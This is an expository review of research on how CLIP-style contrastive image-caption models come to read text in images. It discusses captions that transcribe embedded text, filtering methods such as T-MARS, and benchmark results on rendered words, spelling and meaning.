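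A more general difficulty is that the loss doesn't determine which features a model learns when several would work. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* proves, for a simplified model of the data, that an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it represents a given feature or suppresses it. If a product's shape and its printed name both identified the caption, an encoder could use either. The argument therefore depends most on pairs in which only the text in the image fits the caption, because no other feature can substitute for reading there.

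### Losses on batches with and without text

If ordinary CLIP models have learned to use embedded text, they should match captions more easily in batches that include images with text. In *Less is More*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the losses directly. At Apple, they used 1.1 billion image-caption pairs from public and internal collections, and a text detector found lettering in about 40% of the images. They trained four models: one on all the pairs, one on a random 0.7 billion of them, one on the roughly 0.7 billion pairs whose images had no text, and one on all 1.1 billion with the text in the images blurred. The last two models therefore had no legible text in their training images.

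They then computed each model's loss on 100 random batches from the full collection and on 100 batches from the part without text. Both ordinary models had clearly lower losses on the batches that included text, while the two models trained without legible text had lower losses on the batches without it.

The reversal rules out some simpler explanations, such as that batches from the full collection are easier for any model because their images are more varied and the captions of posters are easy to tell from those of landscapes. If that were the reason, the other two models should also have had lower losses on these batches. Of the two, the model trained on blurred images is the better comparison, since it was trained on the same pictures and captions as the ordinary model, without only the lettering. Its higher loss could be partly due to the unfamiliarity of sharp text, which was absent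 from its training images. Cao and colleagues show the losses on the full collection only as histograms, so the size of the difference is hard to state.

They do report the average losses on the batches without text. The model trained on all 1.1 billion pairs had a loss of 0.87 nats, the one trained on blurred images 0.88, and the one trained on images without text 0.80. The model trained on the random 0.7 billion pairs had a loss of 1.81, which may be a misprint, because this model classifies ImageNet photographs almost as well as the one trained on all the pairs.

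On the full collection, the same model's loss was below 0.87 nats, less than half of the 1.8 nats that 6,783 indistinguishable covers would add. If Apple's collection had only half as many such pairs as the LAION sample, they would still add about 0.8 nats. The model must therefore have learned to tell most of these images apart, though it may have relied partly on artwork and layout.

### The objection that captions describe objects

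Vennam, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Text Semantics in CLIP Image Encoders*, argue that methods like CLIP have no "a priori incentive" to connect text in an image with its meaning, because captions would typically describe the object in the image and not its text. Their example is a large building with a sign that reads "Caesar's". The building is a hotel, and reading the sign as a historical name would mislead anyone describing it.

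This is too simple a description of web captions. A caption can be about an object and still repeat the text in the image, because people often label objects with their names. In the LAION sample, text in the image fits the caption in about 40% of pairs. Even the hotel is a doubtful example, because a caption on a travel site would probably name the hotel, and the sign is the best clue to which of thousands of hotels it is.

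Vennam and colleagues are right that the loss by itself contains no incentive to read, since its formula is the same whether or not captions repeat the lettering in the images. The incentive comes from captions that do repeat it, and it reaches the image encoder through the loss. If every caption on the web described only shapes and colours, CLIP's training would treat street signs much as it treated the numbers that Bleeker and colleagues put only on the images.

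Their objection also concerns meaning, and an encoder could tell written words apart without connecting them to what they mean. But CLIP's image encoder has to match the output of a text encoder that also handles the captions of ordinary photographs. If a poster with the word "lighthouse" and a photograph of a lighthouse both have captions containing that word, training pushes both images towards caption embeddings that have "lighthouse" in common, so the written word and the building end up near each other. For the hotel, the same process would tie the sign to the words that accompany it in captions, such as "hotel" and "Las Vegas", more than to the historical figure. This explanation is plausible for objects and places. It is less obvious for sentiment, which Vennam and colleagues also found in CLIP's embeddings of rendered text, and they call for research into the training conditions that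 produce such results.

### Training without captions, with labels, or by writing captions

Other ways of training an image encoder reward written words differently. SimCLR, for instance, uses a contrastive loss without captions. It makes two altered copies of each image, with different crops and colours, and trains the encoder to match them. Lettering that survives in both copies helps with the matching as much as any other detail. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) laid handwritten digits over ImageNet photographs and trained SimCLR on them. As the number of distinct digits increased, a linear classifier using the encoder's features got better at recognising the digits and worse at recognising the objects.

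So an encoder can learn to distinguish written marks without captions. But SimCLR has no text encoder to connect those marks with words. Its loss does not reward placing a picture of the word "lighthouse" near a photograph of a lighthouse, or giving the same word in two different fonts similar embeddings. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* nevertheless finds that image-only training on web images can come close to CLIP on questions about text and charts, once a language model has learned to interpret the features.

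Training on fixed labels gives the least reward for reading. The researchers who put digits on ImageNet photographs also trained an ordinary classifier on those images, and the number of distinct digits made little difference to its accuracy on objects. The digits did not help predict the labels, so the classifier could ignore them. Labels also contain much less information than captions. As van den Oord and colleagues note, a label from a list of 1,024 categories contains only 10 bits, or 6.9 nats.

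Training a model to generate the caption word by word should reward reading more than the contrastive loss does. A model that has to produce "The Winter Ferry" incurs a loss for every word it fails to predict, while CLIP's loss is almost zero once any part of the title has singled out the caption. Exact spelling and word order also matter, because the model has to output them. But it can guess some words from the ones before, so it doesn't have to read every word from the image.

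The caption-writing model that OpenAI abandoned learned to recognise ImageNet categories three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted a caption's words without their order. OpenAI attributes the difficulty to the variety of text that accompanies images on the web. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023) suggests that weaker zero-shot results may be why caption writing attracted less attention as a way to train image encoders. The survey *Foundational Models Defining a New Era in Vision* (2023) summarises the comparison and reports that caption-writing models generally trail CLIP-style models in zero-shot classification, but that the gap narrows with scale. With Vision Transformers as image encoders, caption-writing models do better on tasks that combine images and language. This would be consistent with these models retaining more of the text in images, but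 the survey doesn't separate reading from the other skills the tasks require.

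## What happens when models are trained with more or fewer transcribing captions

If captions that repeat the words in their images teach CLIP to read, a model trained on more of them should read better, and a model trained on none should read poorly or not at all. Lin and colleagues tested this by training dozens of small CLIP models from scratch on different selections of image-caption pairs from LAION-2B.

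Lin and colleagues selected image-caption pairs by whether the OCR program had found text in the image, by caption overlap rate, or by how far the CLIP score fell when they painted over the text. They trained each model on either 3 million or 12 million pairs, using either a ResNet-50 or a Vision Transformer (ViT-B) as the image encoder. The training settings were the same for every selection of a given size.

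They tested the models on ImageNet and on the DataComp benchmark's 38 tasks, most of which involve recognising what a picture shows. To test reading, they reused their rendered words and computed the CLIP score between each image and the word it showed. As they describe it, this test pairs each image only with the right word, so a model could get a high average by giving every rendered word a high score with every caption.

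A second test makes it less likely that models trained on more transcribing captions simply give every pair a higher score. It uses a million real pairs whose CLIP scores depend heavily on words shared by the image and caption, and a million pairs whose images contain no text. These models gave the first group higher scores and the second group lower ones than models trained on fewer transcribing captions did.

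### Text in the image and text in the caption

The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. Guessing would get 0.1% right.

| Training pairs | ResNet-50, 3M | ResNet-50, 12M | ViT-B, 3M | ViT-B, 12M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4 | 36.0 | 13.1 | 31.4 |
| No text in the image | 22.8 | 40.9 | 16.2 | 37.0 |
| Text in every image | 7.1 | 12.9 | 5.2 | 12.9 |
| Text in every image, overlap rate 0 | 19.3 | 34.9 | 13.2 | 30.2 |
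| Text in every image, overlap rate 30% or more | 3.1 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Text in every image, overlap rate 100% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Training only on images with text cuts accuracy by more than half, almost entirely because of captions that transcribe the text. In the fourth row, all the images contain text but the captions repeat none of it, and the models do almost as well as those trained on random pairs. When captions repeat at least 30% of their words from the image, accuracy falls to about 3% for models trained on 3 million pairs.

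Increasing the training set from 3 million to 12 million pairs raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by 15.6 points when the pairs were chosen at random, but by only half a point when every caption word appeared in the image.

The contrastive loss would lead us to expect this, because when the words in an image are enough to identify its caption, recognising the rest of the picture lowers the loss very little. But the choice of images could also explain it. Pairs with high overlap probably include far more book covers and posters than a random sample, and far fewer photographs of the animals and household objects in ImageNet. A model trained on them would do badly on ImageNet even if it had never learned to read. These results can't separate the two explanations, because selecting by overlap rate changes the images along with the captions. Bleeker and colleagues' experiments with numbered photographs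 show that the loss can make a model neglect the rest of the picture even when the pictures stay the same, though they used much smaller collections.

### Which models learned to read

ImageNet accuracy measures what transcribing captions cost, so the evidence that they cause reading has to come from the reading tests. On LAION, the models trained only on images with text had higher rendered-word scores than those trained on random pairs or on images without text. Lin and colleagues show these scores as charts, but they give exact values for the same experiment on CC12M:

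| Training pairs (3M, from CC12M) | Rendered-word score, ResNet-50 | Rendered-word score, ViT-B | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text in the image | 0.121 | 0.096 | 20.6% | 15.1% |
| Random selection | 0.186 | 0.127 | 20.5% | 14.2% |
| Text in every image | 0.220 | 0.148 | 16.1% | 11.3% |

For both encoders, the rendered-word score rises with the share of images that contain text. Models trained on CC12M show the same pattern. This matters because CC12M's pairs were chosen without CLIP, while CLIP's filtering may have made LAION unusually well suited to learning to read.

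Training only on images with text also lowers ImageNet accuracy less on CC12M than on LAION. Compared with training on random pairs, the ResNet-50 loses 4.4 points on CC12M and 13.3 on LAION. The transcription account predicts this smaller loss because CC12M's captions repeat less of the text in their images.

Even the models trained on images without detected text score above zero. OCR programs miss some lettering, so a few legible words probably remained in the training images. Some of the score may also not come from reading, since the test doesn't show what score a rendered word would get with the wrong caption. OCR errors also put some pairs in the wrong group, so the true effect is probably larger than the measured one.

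Among the LAION models, raising the minimum overlap rate from 30% to 100% did not strengthen reading any further. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because captions with higher overlap tend to be shorter. A three-word caption gives a model less to learn from than a twelve-word one, even if all three words appear in the image. They did not test this explanation by comparing captions of equal length.

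Another possible reason is that one rare word is often enough to identify a caption, so a caption may encourage reading almost as strongly when a third of its words appear in the image as when all of them do.

Selecting pairs by how far their CLIP score fell when the shared words were painted over produced models that read text better than selecting by overlap rate did. In these pairs, OpenAI's CLIP already relied on the words, which were presumably legible, prominent and hard to guess from the rest of the picture. But the models learned little else. In the group where painting over the words lowered the score by at least 0.3, the original images had a mean CLIP score of 0.380, and a ResNet-50 trained on them reached 0.5% accuracy on ImageNet. In the group where painting over the words raised the score, the original images had a mean of 0.326, and accuracy was 12.5%. Choosing training pairs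 for their high CLIP scores can therefore select some of the worst examples for learning about objects.

### Reading tasks improve and seeing tasks get worse

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with BLIP, which learns to match images with captions and to write captions. They trained BLIP on the same kinds of 3-million-pair subsets, then fine-tuned it on tasks that require reading and tasks that don't.

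TextVQA tests question answering about text in photographs, and TextCaps tests captioning that takes such text into account. VQAv2 and COCO are the corresponding tests for ordinary photographs. The question-answering results are percentages, and the captioning results are CIDEr scores, which measure agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The retrieval column gives the percentage of captions for which the model ranked the right image first.

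| Training pairs | TextVQA | TextCaps, writing | TextCaps, retrieval | VQAv2 | COCO, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 15.36 | 53.7 | 56.34 | 71.07 | 115.6 |
| No text in the image | 13.65 | 41.5 | 31.83 | 71.22 | 116.2 |
| Text in every image, overlap rate 0 | 13.97 | 44.6 | 38.05 | 71.11 | 116.3 |
| Text in every image | 19.05 | 92.1 | 70.10 | 68.94 | 108.9 |
| Text in every image, overlap rate 30% or more | 19.28 | 96.9 | 67.28 | 67.40 | 104.9 |
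| Text in every image, overlap rate 100% | 18.47 | 91.3 | 61.83 | 66.18 | 101.2 |

Training only on images with text improves captions that require reading text much more than it worsens captions of ordinary photographs. The TextCaps score rises from 53.7 to 92.1, while the COCO score falls from 115.6 to 108.9.

The second, third and fifth rows matter most for the causal question. A model trained on 3 million images with text, but with captions that repeated none of it, scored barely higher on TextCaps captioning than a model whose training images had no detected text. With an overlap rate of 30% or more, the score more than doubled. Seeing text in images was therefore not enough to teach the model to read it, at least at this scale. Some of the small difference between the second and third rows may come from captions that transcribed text the OCR program missed.

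The BLIP results don't keep improving with overlap either, and all three reading scores in the table are lower at 100% than at 30%. Selecting more strictly for pairs dominated by text eventually hurt both kinds of task. Lin and colleagues selected pairs whose CLIP score fell by a minimum amount when all text was removed from the image. When they raised that minimum from 0.2 to 0.3, TextVQA accuracy dropped from 21.06% to 18.44%, and the COCO score from 98.7 to 95.26. They conclude that transcribing captions help with reading tasks but must be mixed carefully with other data.

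BLIP doesn't isolate the effect of the contrastive loss, because it also learns to write captions, which rewards reading too, perhaps more strongly. Fine-tuning gave every version some practice with text before the test, which should have narrowed the gaps between versions. The size of the gaps is more impressive as a result.

### A larger model trained without detected text

Three million pairs are less than 1% of the 400 million OpenAI used to train CLIP, so Lin and colleagues also trained a CLIP model on a larger selection from LAION-2B. They removed every image in which the OCR program had found text, kept only pairs with a CLIP score above 0.3 and a high enough rating for visual appeal, and removed near-duplicates. This left about 107 million pairs.

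The resulting model had an average rendered-word score of 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's CLIP and 66.6% for OpenCLIP. It had learned a great deal about objects from far fewer pairs, but it showed much less sign of reading.

A model trained on DataComp's unfiltered pool of 128 million pairs is a better comparison in terms of data size. It recognised only 17.6% of ImageNet photographs but had a rendered-word score of 0.268. The other model was three times as accurate on objects but had a lower reading score, which is hard to explain if reading simply comes with general ability.

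The text-free model also differed in ways unrelated to text, because Lin and colleagues chose its training pairs for quality and removed duplicates. This helps explain its high accuracy on objects. It is less clear why this selection would lower its rendered-word score, especially since pairs needed a high CLIP score to be included.

### Filtering out pairs that offer only text

Removing every image with text also throws away useful pictures, such as the wine bottle whose label says "vintage". Maini and colleagues designed T-MARS to keep those and remove pairs in which the text is the only link to the caption. It works in three steps:

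1. A text detector finds where the lettering is, without working out what it says.
2. The program fills those areas with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
3. An existing CLIP model scores the masked image against the original caption, and the program discards the pairs with the lowest scores.

The new model then trains on the original images, with their text intact. Locating text takes about a tenth of the compute needed to recognise it, which matters for collections of billions of images.

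Of the 500 pairs that Maini and colleagues sorted by hand, 103 had captions that matched only the text in the image, and T-MARS removed 95 of these. It kept 46 of the 96 pairs whose captions matched both the text and the rest of the picture, while a filter based on matching characters kept only 21. T-MARS also removed 76 of the 234 pairs whose images had no text, because their captions fitted poorly, so some of its benefit must come from removing bad captions in general.

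Maini and colleagues tested T-MARS on the same 128-million-pair DataComp pool, with the same amount of training for every method. ImageNet accuracy was 17.6% without filtering, 27.3% after filtering by ordinary CLIP score, 29.4% after removing images whose text matched the caption, and 33.0% with T-MARS. Combining T-MARS with a second filter raised accuracy to 33.8%, which is the 6.5-point gain over CLIP filtering that they highlight. T-MARS alone gained 5.7 points.

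The masking seems to be essential. On a pool of 64 million LAION pairs, keeping the half with the highest ordinary CLIP scores lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.3% to 25.7%, while keeping the half whose masked images scored highest raised it to 32.5%. None of these figures measures reading separately, so they support the claim that text-only pairs are bad for learning about objects, but not that such pairs cause CLIP to read.

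### What one more pair is worth

Maini and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment to measure the value of different kinds of image-text pair. They took ImageNet photographs with their titles and other accompanying text, and made several versions of each pair. In some, they wrote the title or an unrelated phrase on the photograph. In others, they replaced the photograph with an unrelated picture, with or without the title written on it. They added varying numbers of each kind to a base of 180,000 ordinary pairs and measured accuracy on ten ImageNet categories.

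| Added pairs | Change in accuracy per million pairs |
|---|---|
| Unrelated picture with the title written on it (text-only) | −0.89 |
| Unrelated picture without text (mislabelled) | −0.80 |
| Right picture without text | +0.23 |
| Right picture with an unrelated phrase | +0.24 |
| Right picture with the title written on it | +0.27 |

If accuracy is expressed as a fraction here, as seems likely, 10,000 text-only pairs would lower it by about 0.9 percentage points, and 10,000 good pairs would raise it by about a quarter of a point.

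Text on a useful picture did no harm, even when it matched the caption, so text does not always keep a model from learning visual features. Pairs with text did harm only when the picture offered nothing else to learn. These pairs did about as much harm as mislabelled ones, which suggests that learning to read did little extra damage. Every run used 600 batches of 1,024 pairs, so each text-only pair also took the place of a better one.

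When testing the useful kinds of pair, Maini and colleagues added 90,000 text-only pairs to the base. Without them, the model treated titles written on the right pictures like random text, although the titles matched the captions. Maini and colleagues don't give figures for this, and a longer run might have turned out differently. But the result agrees with the argument that pairs in which only the text fits the caption provide the strongest training signal for reading.

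These results seem to conflict with the 3% accuracy that Lin and colleagues found for high-overlap captions, since many of those images must also have shown something relevant to their captions. The difference may lie in the rest of the training data. In the experiment by Maini and colleagues, the images in the 180,000 ordinary pairs contained no text, so the model could match them to their captions only by learning about the pictures. In the high-overlap selections, nearly every image contained a word that gave away its caption, so a model could match most pairs using the text alone. Text in a useful picture may therefore be harmful when text is enough to match nearly every pair, but not in a mixed collection.

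### Reading as a by-product of scale

Lin and colleagues contrast their explanation with emergence, the appearance of new abilities as models grow or train for longer. *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence for a sudden change. In CLIP models trained on DataComp-1B, the ability to read appeared abruptly after about 200 million training samples, while ImageNet accuracy began improving much earlier. The change came at about the same point whether the full training run was 256 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion samples.

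This describes when reading appears but doesn't establish its cause. All these models trained on web captions, many of which presumably repeated words from their images. The paper suggests that the contrastive loss favours learning what images depict before learning the written symbols in them, which is compatible with transcribing captions being the cause of reading.

Scale alone doesn't explain the CC12M and BLIP results, in which models of the same design, trained on the same number of pairs, read text unequally well when their captions differed. Scale could still be necessary, because transcribing captions may not have much effect until a model has had a certain amount of training.

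### Images of text without captions

Exposure to text in images is a more serious rival explanation, because a model that trains on enough of these images might learn to tell written words apart without any captions. BLIP gained little from images whose captions ignored their text, but it was still trained to match and write those captions. A model trained on images alone has a different training objective, so BLIP's result may not apply to it.

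*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* tested this with encoders of 2 billion parameters. An image-only model learned by matching altered views of the same image, much like SimCLR. CLIP learned from the same web images and their captions. The researchers then froze each encoder, connected it to the language model Llama 3, and trained the connection and the language model to answer questions about images. The scores below come from four tests that involve text or charts.

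| Encoder and training images | Average | ChartQA | OCRBench | TextVQA | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images with captions | 36.1 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 52.6 | 26.0 |
| Image-only, all images | 26.8 | 23.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 19.0 |
| Image-only, the 50.3% with text | 33.2 | 31.4 | 27.3 | 51.3 | 23.0 |
| Image-only, the 1.3% with charts, tables or documents | 40.4 | 47.5 | 29.4 | 52.8 | 32.0 |

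When both models trained on the same images, CLIP scored 9.3 points higher than the image-only model. But the image-only model improved as more of its training images contained text, and it overtook CLIP on average when it trained only on charts and documents. Each model trained on 2 billion images, counting repeats, so the one limited to charts and documents went through its small collection about 77 times. A larger image-only model, with 7 billion parameters, also caught up with a CLIP model of the same size after training on 8 billion images from the full collection.

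An encoder can therefore preserve useful information about written text without training on captions. The caption-free encoder's lead over CLIP is less impressive than it looks, though, because the table doesn't include a CLIP model trained on the same charts and documents. Most of the lead also comes from ChartQA and DocVQA, where understanding layout helps, and CLIP still scores higher on OCRBench.

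The test also trains the language model on questions and written answers, which teach it which visual patterns correspond to which words. The image-only encoder never learned this in its own training, and for the test it only has to keep the shapes of the letters distinct. CLIP, by contrast, can match an image of a word with the word itself without further training. Since image-only training involves no text encoder, exposure to text in images can explain how an encoder learns to distinguish letter shapes, but not how CLIP learns to match them with words.

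In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training on a smaller scale, using CLIP and DINO, an image-only method, with the same encoder design and the same 10 million images. Linear probes on ImageNet gave nearly the same accuracy, 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO. When each was connected to a language model, CLIP answered 47.5% of questions about text in images correctly and DINO 40.0%. On documents and charts they were almost equal, at 33.2% and 33.1%. With a different language model, CLIP's lead on questions about text shrank from 7.5 points to 3.8, so part of the gap depends on how well the language model can use the features.

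Liu and colleagues also compared images that each showed a different letter or digit. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.877 for DINO and 0.713 for CLIP, so CLIP separated the characters more clearly. For simple patterns such as grids and dots, DINO's similarity was slightly lower than CLIP's (0.478 against 0.497), so DINO doesn't give all images more similar embeddings than CLIP does. Captions seem to have made written characters in particular more distinct, although the comparison doesn't show which captions were responsible.

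Newer image-only models still have difficulty with text in images. *DINOv3* (2025) reports large gains over its predecessor in classifying street signs, logos and products, but still a large gap to models trained with captions. It attributes the gap to the lack of paired text, which makes it harder to learn what the characters stand for.

Models trained on images alone may still learn more than the shapes of letters. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compared which words image models and text encoders represent as similar. In the two largest DINOv3 models it tested, 12–14% of a word's ten nearest neighbours matched those in the text encoders, compared with at most 5% in image models without detectable word meaning. Similar spelling accounts for some of the agreement, but apparently not all of it. Perhaps the models learn which words appear on similar objects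 or in similar places.

The paper also fine-tuned ten models with a contrastive loss on images in which a detector had found no text. One of the DINOv3 models got better at finding synonyms and grouping nouns, while the other nine models barely changed. Captions that transcribe nothing can sometimes make existing knowledge of written words easier to recover. For that one model, such captions could have contributed to what looks like reading, and comparisons based only on transcribing captions would miss this effect.

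## What kind of reading CLIP learns

A CLIP model can read in some sense if it gives a high score to a picture of a word paired with the same word as text, but the score doesn't show how well it reads. "Reading" can refer to at least four abilities, and a model may have some without the others.

| Ability | What would show it | What could pass for it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that an image contains text | Separating images with text from images without it | Recognising posters and screenshots by their layout |
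| Telling one word from another | Picking the written word from a list, whatever the font | Registering the word's length and a letter or two, if the rest of the list looks different |
| Getting the letters and their order right | Picking the word over a misspelling or an anagram | Recognising a familiar word by its overall shape |
| Representing what the words mean | Connecting a word with its synonyms and with the thing it names, or a sentence with its message | Similar spelling, or a single word that gives the answer away |

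The easiest kind of reading is noticing that an image contains text. Even ImageNet models have features that respond to text, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, although these features are too coarse to tell words apart. In *Memes in the Wild*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features to sort memes into captioned pictures, plain text and screenshots. It correctly classified 95.6% of the memes in a Facebook collection, all of which were captioned pictures. This doesn't require knowing what the words are, because a page of text looks very different from a captioned photograph.

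### OpenAI's five reading tests

In 2021 OpenAI tested CLIP on five datasets that involve reading. MNIST consists of single handwritten digits, SVHN of house numbers photographed from the street, and IIIT5K of single words cropped from photographs. The task in Hateful Memes is to classify memes as hateful or not. The task in SST-2 is to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and OpenAI rendered these sentences as images.

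| Test | Zero-shot CLIP | Linear probe on CLIP | Best linear probe on 56 other models | Best published result in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.4 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 99.8 |
| SVHN, whole numbers | 51.0 | – | – | 96.4 |
| IIIT5K, list of 1,000 words | 90.0 | – | – | 98.9 |
| Hateful Memes | 63.3 | 77.3 | 58.6 | 78.0 |
| SST-2 as images | 67.9 | 80.5 | 59.0 | 97.5 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except on Hateful Memes, where they are the chance that the model ranks a random hateful meme above a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 50% on that measure.

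The IIIT5K result is the clearest evidence that CLIP can tell words apart. CLIP chose the right word nine times in ten, while guessing would succeed once in a thousand tries. An early deep-learning system for reading words had about the same accuracy in 2014. But CLIP chose each word from a list rather than transcribing it. An encoder that registers only the first letter and approximate length of "HOTEL" would get it right if no other word on the list starts with H and has about five letters. A list that also contained "MOTEL" and "HOVEL" would be a much harder test.

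CLIP can find the right word among a thousand, so its zero-shot result on MNIST's ten digits is surprisingly poor. A linear classifier on the raw pixels gets 92.5% of the digits right, 4 points more than CLIP, although the comparison is a little unfair because that classifier was trained on labelled digits and zero-shot CLIP was not. A linear probe on CLIP's image features gets 99.2%, so the features separate the digits almost perfectly. This suggests that the main weakness is in matching those features to captions that name the digits.

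SVHN is harder because the answer is a whole number with several digits. When OpenAI inspected the results, CLIP seemed to have difficulty with repeated characters and with the blurry, low-resolution pictures. An encoder that registers which characters occur but not how often would have trouble with repeated characters. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the errors involved them.

### Printed words, loose digits and quotation marks

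CLIP did best on printed words and worst on digits, which fits what its training rewarded. Web captions seldom repeat the number on a house, and the digit 7 alone does little to distinguish one caption from another. OpenAI searched its training data for images similar to those in MNIST and found almost none, while digitally rendered text was common.

The five tests can't show whether CLIP reads certain text because captions repeated it or only because the encoder had seen it in images. Handwriting itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since the paper label on the apple was also handwritten. Digits aren't especially hard to learn from the contrastive loss either, as Bleeker and colleagues' numbered photographs show. A better test would compare numbers that captions often repeat, such as years and model numbers, with house numbers of the same size and sharpness. If repetition in captions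 matters, CLIP should read the years and model numbers better.

The wording of the candidate captions also matters. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that CLIP did better on reading tasks when the candidates put quotation marks around the word or number, though it doesn't give the size of the gain. The quotation marks don't change the image embedding, so the gain must come from a change in the caption embedding. This is likely because web captions put titles and the words on signs in quotation marks, so the text encoder could have learned to treat "lighthouse" in quotation marks more as a written word and less as a building. The usual "A photo of a" template has the opposite effect, because it presents the label as a description of the picture.

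### Longer words and rarer words

Lin and colleagues also used their rendered words to examine which words CLIP matches best. They tested the 400,000 most frequent words in LAION-2B's captions, in four combinations of black, white and grey. They repeated the test with two-word strings, and with words that appeared in both a caption and its image.

Rarer words scored slightly higher than common ones with both OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP. This is consistent with the argument that rare words reduce the loss most, but the effect is small, and rare words also tend to be longer. Longer single words scored higher, which Lin and colleagues suggest is because the text encoder splits words into pieces in a way that makes long words more distinctive. Words from the shared vocabulary also scored higher than words from captions in general, as expected if CLIP learns to read from captions that transcribe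 text.

For two-word strings, the trend reversed and the scores gradually fell when the strings became very long. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that CLIP reads word by word. But if longer strings had to be drawn in smaller letters to fit the image, the scores could have fallen simply because the text was less legible. They also compare CLIP's reading to a "bag of words", a list that records which words occur but not their order. Their evidence is that after the shared words had been removed, painting over an image's remaining text usually lowered the score a little further. They point out that this drop could also come from the larger damaged area or from shared words that the OCR program had missed.

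### Spelling

Recognising exact spelling takes more precise reading than choosing from a list of unrelated words. In an example from Cao and colleagues, CLIP correctly recognises a picture of a duck but gets it wrong when they add the word "goose" to the picture. It may even choose the caption "goase", which isn't a word. They attribute this to the text encoder splitting "goose" and "goase" into similar pieces.

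This is only one example, but it suggests that a nearly correct spelling can be enough for a high score, even if the caption is meaningless. Either encoder could be the cause. If the text encoder gives "goose" and "goase" almost the same embedding, CLIP will score them almost the same, however precisely the image encoder reads the letters. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) notes that CLIP's text encoders do worse than language models such as BERT on tests of language understanding, and describes them as better suited to matching text with images than to making fine distinctions within language.

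A second case of matching without meaning comes from an experiment based on the Stroop test, in which psychologists show people the name of one colour printed in another. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) printed the invented word "zarp" in various colours, and CLIP picked "zarp" over the ink colour in every trial. Elsewhere in the study, invented words made CLIP more likely to pick the ink colour, perhaps because the invented word was not among the options in those trials. CLIP also matches the random letter strings in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* well. In both experiments, the wrong options looked nothing like the right one, so recognising a few letters would have been enough.

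Comparing pictures of words with each other tests the image encoder without involving the text encoder. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* did this with 1,561 words, names and invented words. It rendered each one on the same 96 photographs, subtracted the image encoder's response to a scrambled patch in the same place, and averaged the results. It then looked up each word's ten nearest neighbours. For 150 of the words, the vocabulary contained both a synonym and a word that differed by one letter, such as "flashlight" and "touch" for "torch".

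| Is it among the ten nearest neighbours? | CLIP | Untrained image encoder | Text encoders given the words as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word that differs by one letter | 85% | 33% | 21–26% |
| The plural, or the word without its negative prefix | 99% | 5% | 87–89% |
| The capital, for a country | 55% | 2% | 60–98% |
| A synonym | 20% | 1% | 69–74% |

In CLIP, "touch" is far more likely than "flashlight" to be a close neighbour of "torch". The three nearest neighbours of "porsche" are "porch", "perch" and "epoch". Visual overlap explains part of this, since two words that differ by one letter usually share most of their pixels, and even an untrained encoder places a third of these pairs close together. Plurals are more informative because adding an s to a centred word shifts all its letters, so the pixels no longer line up. The untrained encoder nearly always fails to place a word close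 to its plural, but CLIP almost never fails. CLIP must therefore have learned something about sequences of letters that still holds when their position changes.

CLIP may still be able to tell "torch" from "touch", since close neighbours aren't identical. *Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) tested this in MetaCLIP with photographs and 90 pairs of words such as "horse" and "house". It compared a photograph of a horse with an image of the word "horse" and an image of the word "house". By the encoder's last layers, the photograph was on average more similar to the image of the right word. One letter can therefore change how the model represents a word, at least between familiar words with different meanings.

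The results with nonsense strings and one-letter neighbours are only weak evidence about whether CLIP learns letter order. Karki and colleagues also trained 26 linear probes on pictures of single words, each to detect one letter, and recovered a good deal of information about the letters. They did the same for word length, after subtracting what a probe could learn from a blank rectangle as wide as the word. But a probe that finds an r in "form" will also find one in "from", so the letter probes don't test order either. Anagrams would be the natural test because they change only the order of the letters.

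### The meaning of single words

CLIP's embeddings of pictures of words contain some information about what the words refer to. The nearest neighbour of "germany" is "berlin", which spelling can't explain, and over half of the 60 countries in the vocabulary have their capital among their ten nearest neighbours. Brand names also lie near other brands from the same industry more often than in an untrained encoder. The weak result for synonyms shows how limited this is. Both meaning and letter shapes affect which words are close in CLIP's image encoder, whereas meaning is the main factor in a text encoder.

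The link between a word and the thing it names is stronger. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* rendered 200 ImageNet category names as images and compared their features with the average features of the photographs in each of the 1,000 categories. In CLIP, the right category was among the ten nearest for 85.5% of the names, versus 1% by chance.

One would expect this pattern if an image of a written word and a photograph end up close together because their captions share a word. Two synonyms don't share such a word. Each can end up near photographs of the same object while remaining some distance from the other, because the features also reflect their different letters.

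These figures don't translate directly into CLIP scores, because the paper measured features from the encoder's final layer, before the step that maps them into the space shared with captions. Captions also aren't the only possible source of such knowledge, since DINOv3-H, which was trained on images alone, placed 60% of capitals near their countries and found the right category for 64.5% of the names.

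### Sentences and their sentiment

A sentence is a better test of meaning than a name, particularly if it expresses an opinion that no photograph could show. The linear probe on CLIP correctly classified 80.5% of OpenAI's rendered SST-2 review sentences, compared with 59.0% for the best of the other image models. However, a simple text classifier that combines the vectors of a sentence's words and ignores their order gets 80.0%, because words like "dull" and "brilliant" are usually enough to identify the opinion. To get its score, CLIP's encoder must have learned something useful about the words, but it need not have learned how they combine.

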